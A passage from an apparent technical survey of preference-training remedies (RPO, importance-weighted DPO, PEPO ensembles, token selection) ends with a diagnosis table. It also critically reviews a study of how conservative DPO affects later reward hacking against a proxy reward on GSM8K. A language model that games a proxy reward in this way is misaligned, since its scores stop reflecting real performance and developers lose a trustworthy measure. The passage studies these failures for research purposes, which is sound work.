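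The same experiments tested relabelling together with ensembles. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of the models from all rounds was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the minimum both came close to the best method, training one new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. That method is simpler and needs only one reward model during policy training, though training the reward model takes longer each round.

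Every round also requires new comparisons and another policy run. For DPO, collecting new pairs is not always worthwhile, because weak policies often learn more from other models' responses than from their own. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that distribution shift may not be the main factor in how well such training works.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Liu, Lu and colleagues add a term to DPO's loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. They call the method RPO (regularised preference optimisation):

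$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the added term. Suppose there are three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a single label that prefers $a$ to $b$. DPO's loss is lowest when $b$ has zero probability, no matter how the rest is divided between $a$ and $c$. A policy that gives $a$ and $c$ a probability of 0.5 each is therefore optimal, even if $c$ is the worst response. With the added term, only a policy that always produces $a$ is optimal.

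The supervised term can also counteract the fall in the chosen response's probability. In the earlier gradient example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an overlap of 5, a DPO step changed the chosen log-probability by −1 and the rejected one by −4. Adding the supervised term with a relative strength of 0.5 makes these changes +1 and −1.5. The gap between the two responses then grows by 2.5 instead of 3, but the chosen response becomes more likely.

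Liu and colleagues derive RPO from a pessimistic problem, in which the policy is trained to maximise its reward under a reward function chosen to fit the labels while giving that policy a low reward. They guarantee that the trained policy can compete with any policy whose responses the data covers well, but this guarantee provides little information about better responses missing from the data. They report better results than DPO with two Zephyr models of about 7 billion parameters, but later comparisons by other groups are less favourable, as the next two subsections describe.

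RPO takes almost no extra compute, because DPO already calculates the chosen response's log-probability. Its main risk is that it trains the model to imitate whichever response is labelled as chosen. If "Jacob Zuma" is wrongly labelled as chosen, the supervised term directly trains the model to give that answer. RPO also works poorly on pairs whose chosen responses are worse than the policy's own. When the chosen responses are good but come from other models, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* mentions the simpler option of fine-tuning on them before preference training.

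### Importance sampling for DPO

DPO keeps training on the same pairs even after the policy has become unlikely to write them. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by a capped version of the weight that Ackermann and colleagues use to refit reward models:

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)},\ \epsilon\right)$$

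The paper's printed formula takes a maximum, but its text describes a cap, which requires a minimum. The cap $\epsilon$ prevents a few pairs from dominating training, and $\epsilon = e \approx 2.7$ worked best in the paper's tests. The derivation treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. An implementation should do the same, since otherwise the policy could lower the loss by making both responses unlikely.

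The two policies from the earlier DPO example had the same margin. The weight is 1/2 × 1/200 = 0.0025 for policy A and 2 × 1/50 = 0.04 for policy B. Training nearly stops on the pair in both cases, although only policy A had lost probability on the good response. The weight therefore limits further change on a pair whether or not the change so far was good.

In the experiments with Llama 3.2 3B and a gold reward model, the weighting worked like automatic early stopping. At $\beta = 0.01$, the weighted version settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and its performance did not decline, while DPO and RPO both over-optimised. At $\beta = 0.1$, it reached both a higher KL divergence and a higher win rate than the other methods, so its advantage was not simply that it changed the policy less.

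Nguyen and colleagues also trained on dialogue and instruction data without a gold model. $\chi$PO, in the table, is DPO with a stronger penalty on drift.

| Method | Dialogue, win rate against chosen responses | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| $\chi$PO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance sampling | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

The dialogue result, averaged over three seeds, is the clearest gain. The differences on AlpacaEval 2 are too small to rank the methods, because a 6% win rate there has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

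The weights add almost no computation, but they do not correct for the distribution shift when models other than the reference policy wrote the preference pairs. All the results are for a single model with 3 billion parameters.

### An ensemble of DPO policies

PEPO, from Barla and colleagues, is meant for that case because it does not require knowing which model wrote the pairs. It divides the preference data into $L$ parts and trains a separate DPO policy on each part, storing each policy as a small set of added weights. When generating text, it takes the lowest probability that any of these policies gives to each response, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one.

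Suppose one policy gives a good response, an odd one and an ordinary one probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, while another gives them 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. Ignoring a correction that PEPO makes for each prompt, the lowest probabilities for the three responses are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.77 for the good response and 0.08 for the odd one, so a response becomes likely only if every policy gives it a fairly high probability.

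The minimum over whole responses needs repeated sampling, so the main experiments apply the rule one token at a time. With two or three policies, the win rate rose and then levelled off, whereas DPO's fell. At each method's best epoch, the win rates against the starting model were as follows:

| Starting model | PEPO | $\chi$PO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

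These leads are much larger than the reported errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. Training takes a similar amount of compute to DPO because each policy is trained on only part of the data, but generation has to run every policy. Adding more policies eventually made results worse because each had too little data. PEPO also produces no single model that a developer could train further, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as a last step. Their proof covers a finite table of prompts and responses and does not extend to neural networks. As with reward models, an error that appears throughout the data will probably appear in every policy.

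### Does conservative training make later reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution is less safe, contrary to the assumption behind all these methods. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. They then trained each resulting model with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. The reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter models, also trained on UltraFeedback. They used accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward.

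Reward hacking was measured by dividing the proxy reward and the accuracy each by its starting magnitude, then subtracting the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. "Hacking damage" is the area under this gap over the run, counting only the parts where the gap is positive.

| $\beta$ in DPO | Hacking damage | Ensemble disagreement | Distance from reward-model data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 | about 0.175 |
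| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 | between the other two |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 | about 0.163 |

The most conservative policy suffered the most damage, although its responses were the closest to the reward models' training data. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. They argue that a high $\beta$ concentrates the policy on a narrow range of responses, that the reward models disagree on these responses, and that training then exploits them.

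The measure of damage is the weakest part of this evidence. It divides the change in reward by the starting score, which is arbitrary because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Suppose the proxy reward rises by 0.5 in two runs while accuracy stays the same. If the reward started at 0.01 in one run and at 1 in the other, the measured gaps between reward and accuracy are 50 and 0.5, even though the amount of hacking is the same.

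The gap was also negative most of the time in all three runs. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as the proxy overestimating true performance, but by their definition it means that accuracy rose more, or fell less, than the proxy reward in relative terms. The damage figure excludes those periods. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell as far as −3 million. That could happen if the first measurement found no correct answers. The formula would then divide later accuracies by about 0.0000001, turning an accuracy of 36% into 3 million. The run with the lowest $\beta$ may therefore have improved greatly, but Sahoo and colleagues do not report the accuracy curves that would settle this.

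The penalty on drift during reinforcement learning was also proportional to $\beta$, so the runs differed in both stages, and any effect could come from either.

The measurements also don't support the proposed mechanism. The policies' entropy, a measure of how varied their next-token choices are, was almost identical at 0.81 to 0.82, and it rose slightly in the most conservative policy during reinforcement learning. Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the proof in their appendix concludes that it rises. That proof also omits the reference policy's probabilities, so it holds only if the reference policy gives all responses equal probability. In general, a very high $\beta$ makes the policy nearly match the reference policy, including its entropy.

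Disagreement among the three reward models can rise even when responses appear familiar. Familiarity is measured here by distance from the average hidden state of the training responses, and a response near the average of several clusters can be far from every training example. Disagreement can also rise because the models add different constants to their scores.

With three values of $\beta$ and no repeated runs reported, an increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. The "optimal" $\beta$ of 1.08 comes from fitting a curve with three free parameters to three points, so the fit is exact by construction, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. The online prompts came from the GSM8K test set, so the measured accuracy is weak evidence of performance on new problems.

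The experiment therefore gives no reason to lower $\beta$. It does show a limit of conservative DPO, which is that staying close to the reference policy cannot fix a different reward model used later in training, especially one trained on general instructions and applied to mathematics. A better test would keep the online penalty fixed, use several seeds, include the much lower values of $\beta$ common in practice, and plot raw accuracy against KL divergence.

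### Where token selection fits

Only better labels can fix a consistent labelling error, such as a preference for the outdated answer about the president. A KL penalty slows the learning of the error, an ensemble trained on those labels agrees on it, RPO trains the model to imitate it, and SePO may concentrate training on it. An ensemble can help against random errors in the same way as SePO's scorer model, by following the majority.

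Selection has a clearer advantage when the labels are right but most of the tokens are irrelevant, for example when two responses share long passages and differ in one name. None of the other methods can separate the name from the rest of the response. There is still little evidence that selection delays over-optimisation (see the previous section), so it makes most sense as a refinement once the labels and pairs have passed their checks.

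In tests of combined methods, an ensemble with a small KL penalty worked better than either alone, and fresh labels with ensembles worked about as well as fresh labels with one larger dataset. Yoon et al. and Saini et al. applied token selection to pairs of the policy's own responses, but generated those pairs only once. The token weights in TIS-DPO, from Liu et al., estimate reward and do not correct for the policy's drift, despite the "importance sampling" in its name. Nobody seems to have published a test of token selection combined with a reward-model ensemble, repeated relabelling or Nguyen et al.'s weights.

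Token selection should combine easily with some other limits. A KL penalty computed on newly sampled responses covers every token, so it would restore the limit on drift that SimPO-like selection losses lack. Importance weights should use the probability of the whole response, because weights based only on the selected tokens would miss changes elsewhere. A supervised loss is harder to combine with selection, because it trains the policy on the tokens that selection left out if it is applied to all tokens, and may not preserve fluent text if it is applied only to the selected ones. Each combination needs to be compared with each of its parts alone.

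### A first remedy for each diagnosis

The table applies once the developer has run the checks on prompts, pairs and labels. When a label problem occurs alongside another problem, fixing the labels comes first, because every other method relies on them.

| Diagnosis | First remedy | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy drift, with a reward model | Keep the checkpoint with the best trusted win rate. If that is not good enough, label the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model on all the data. | Judgements at each checkpoint; new comparisons and another policy run for each round of labels | Good for stopping early; moderate for relabelling, mostly from small models and simulated judges |
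| Policy drift, in DPO | Keep the best checkpoint in the same way, then try importance weights if the reference policy wrote the pairs. | Judgements at each checkpoint; almost no extra compute for the weights | Good for stopping early; limited for the weights, which rest on one study of a 3-billion-parameter model |
| New prompts | Label responses to the new prompts, then recalibrate or retrain the signal. | About 100 labels for a first recalibration; many more for retraining | Limited, with few direct tests |
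| Weak pairs | Find better chosen responses, or use the policy's own pairs if a trusted judge prefers them. | Generating and labelling new responses | Good that better chosen responses help; moderate for the choice of source |
| Noisy labels | Relabel a sample, then correct or remove doubtful pairs. If the errors are random, consider an ensemble with a cautious rule. | A trusted judge's time; several reward models to train and run | Moderate for ensembles against random errors; none of the training methods reliably corrects consistent ones |
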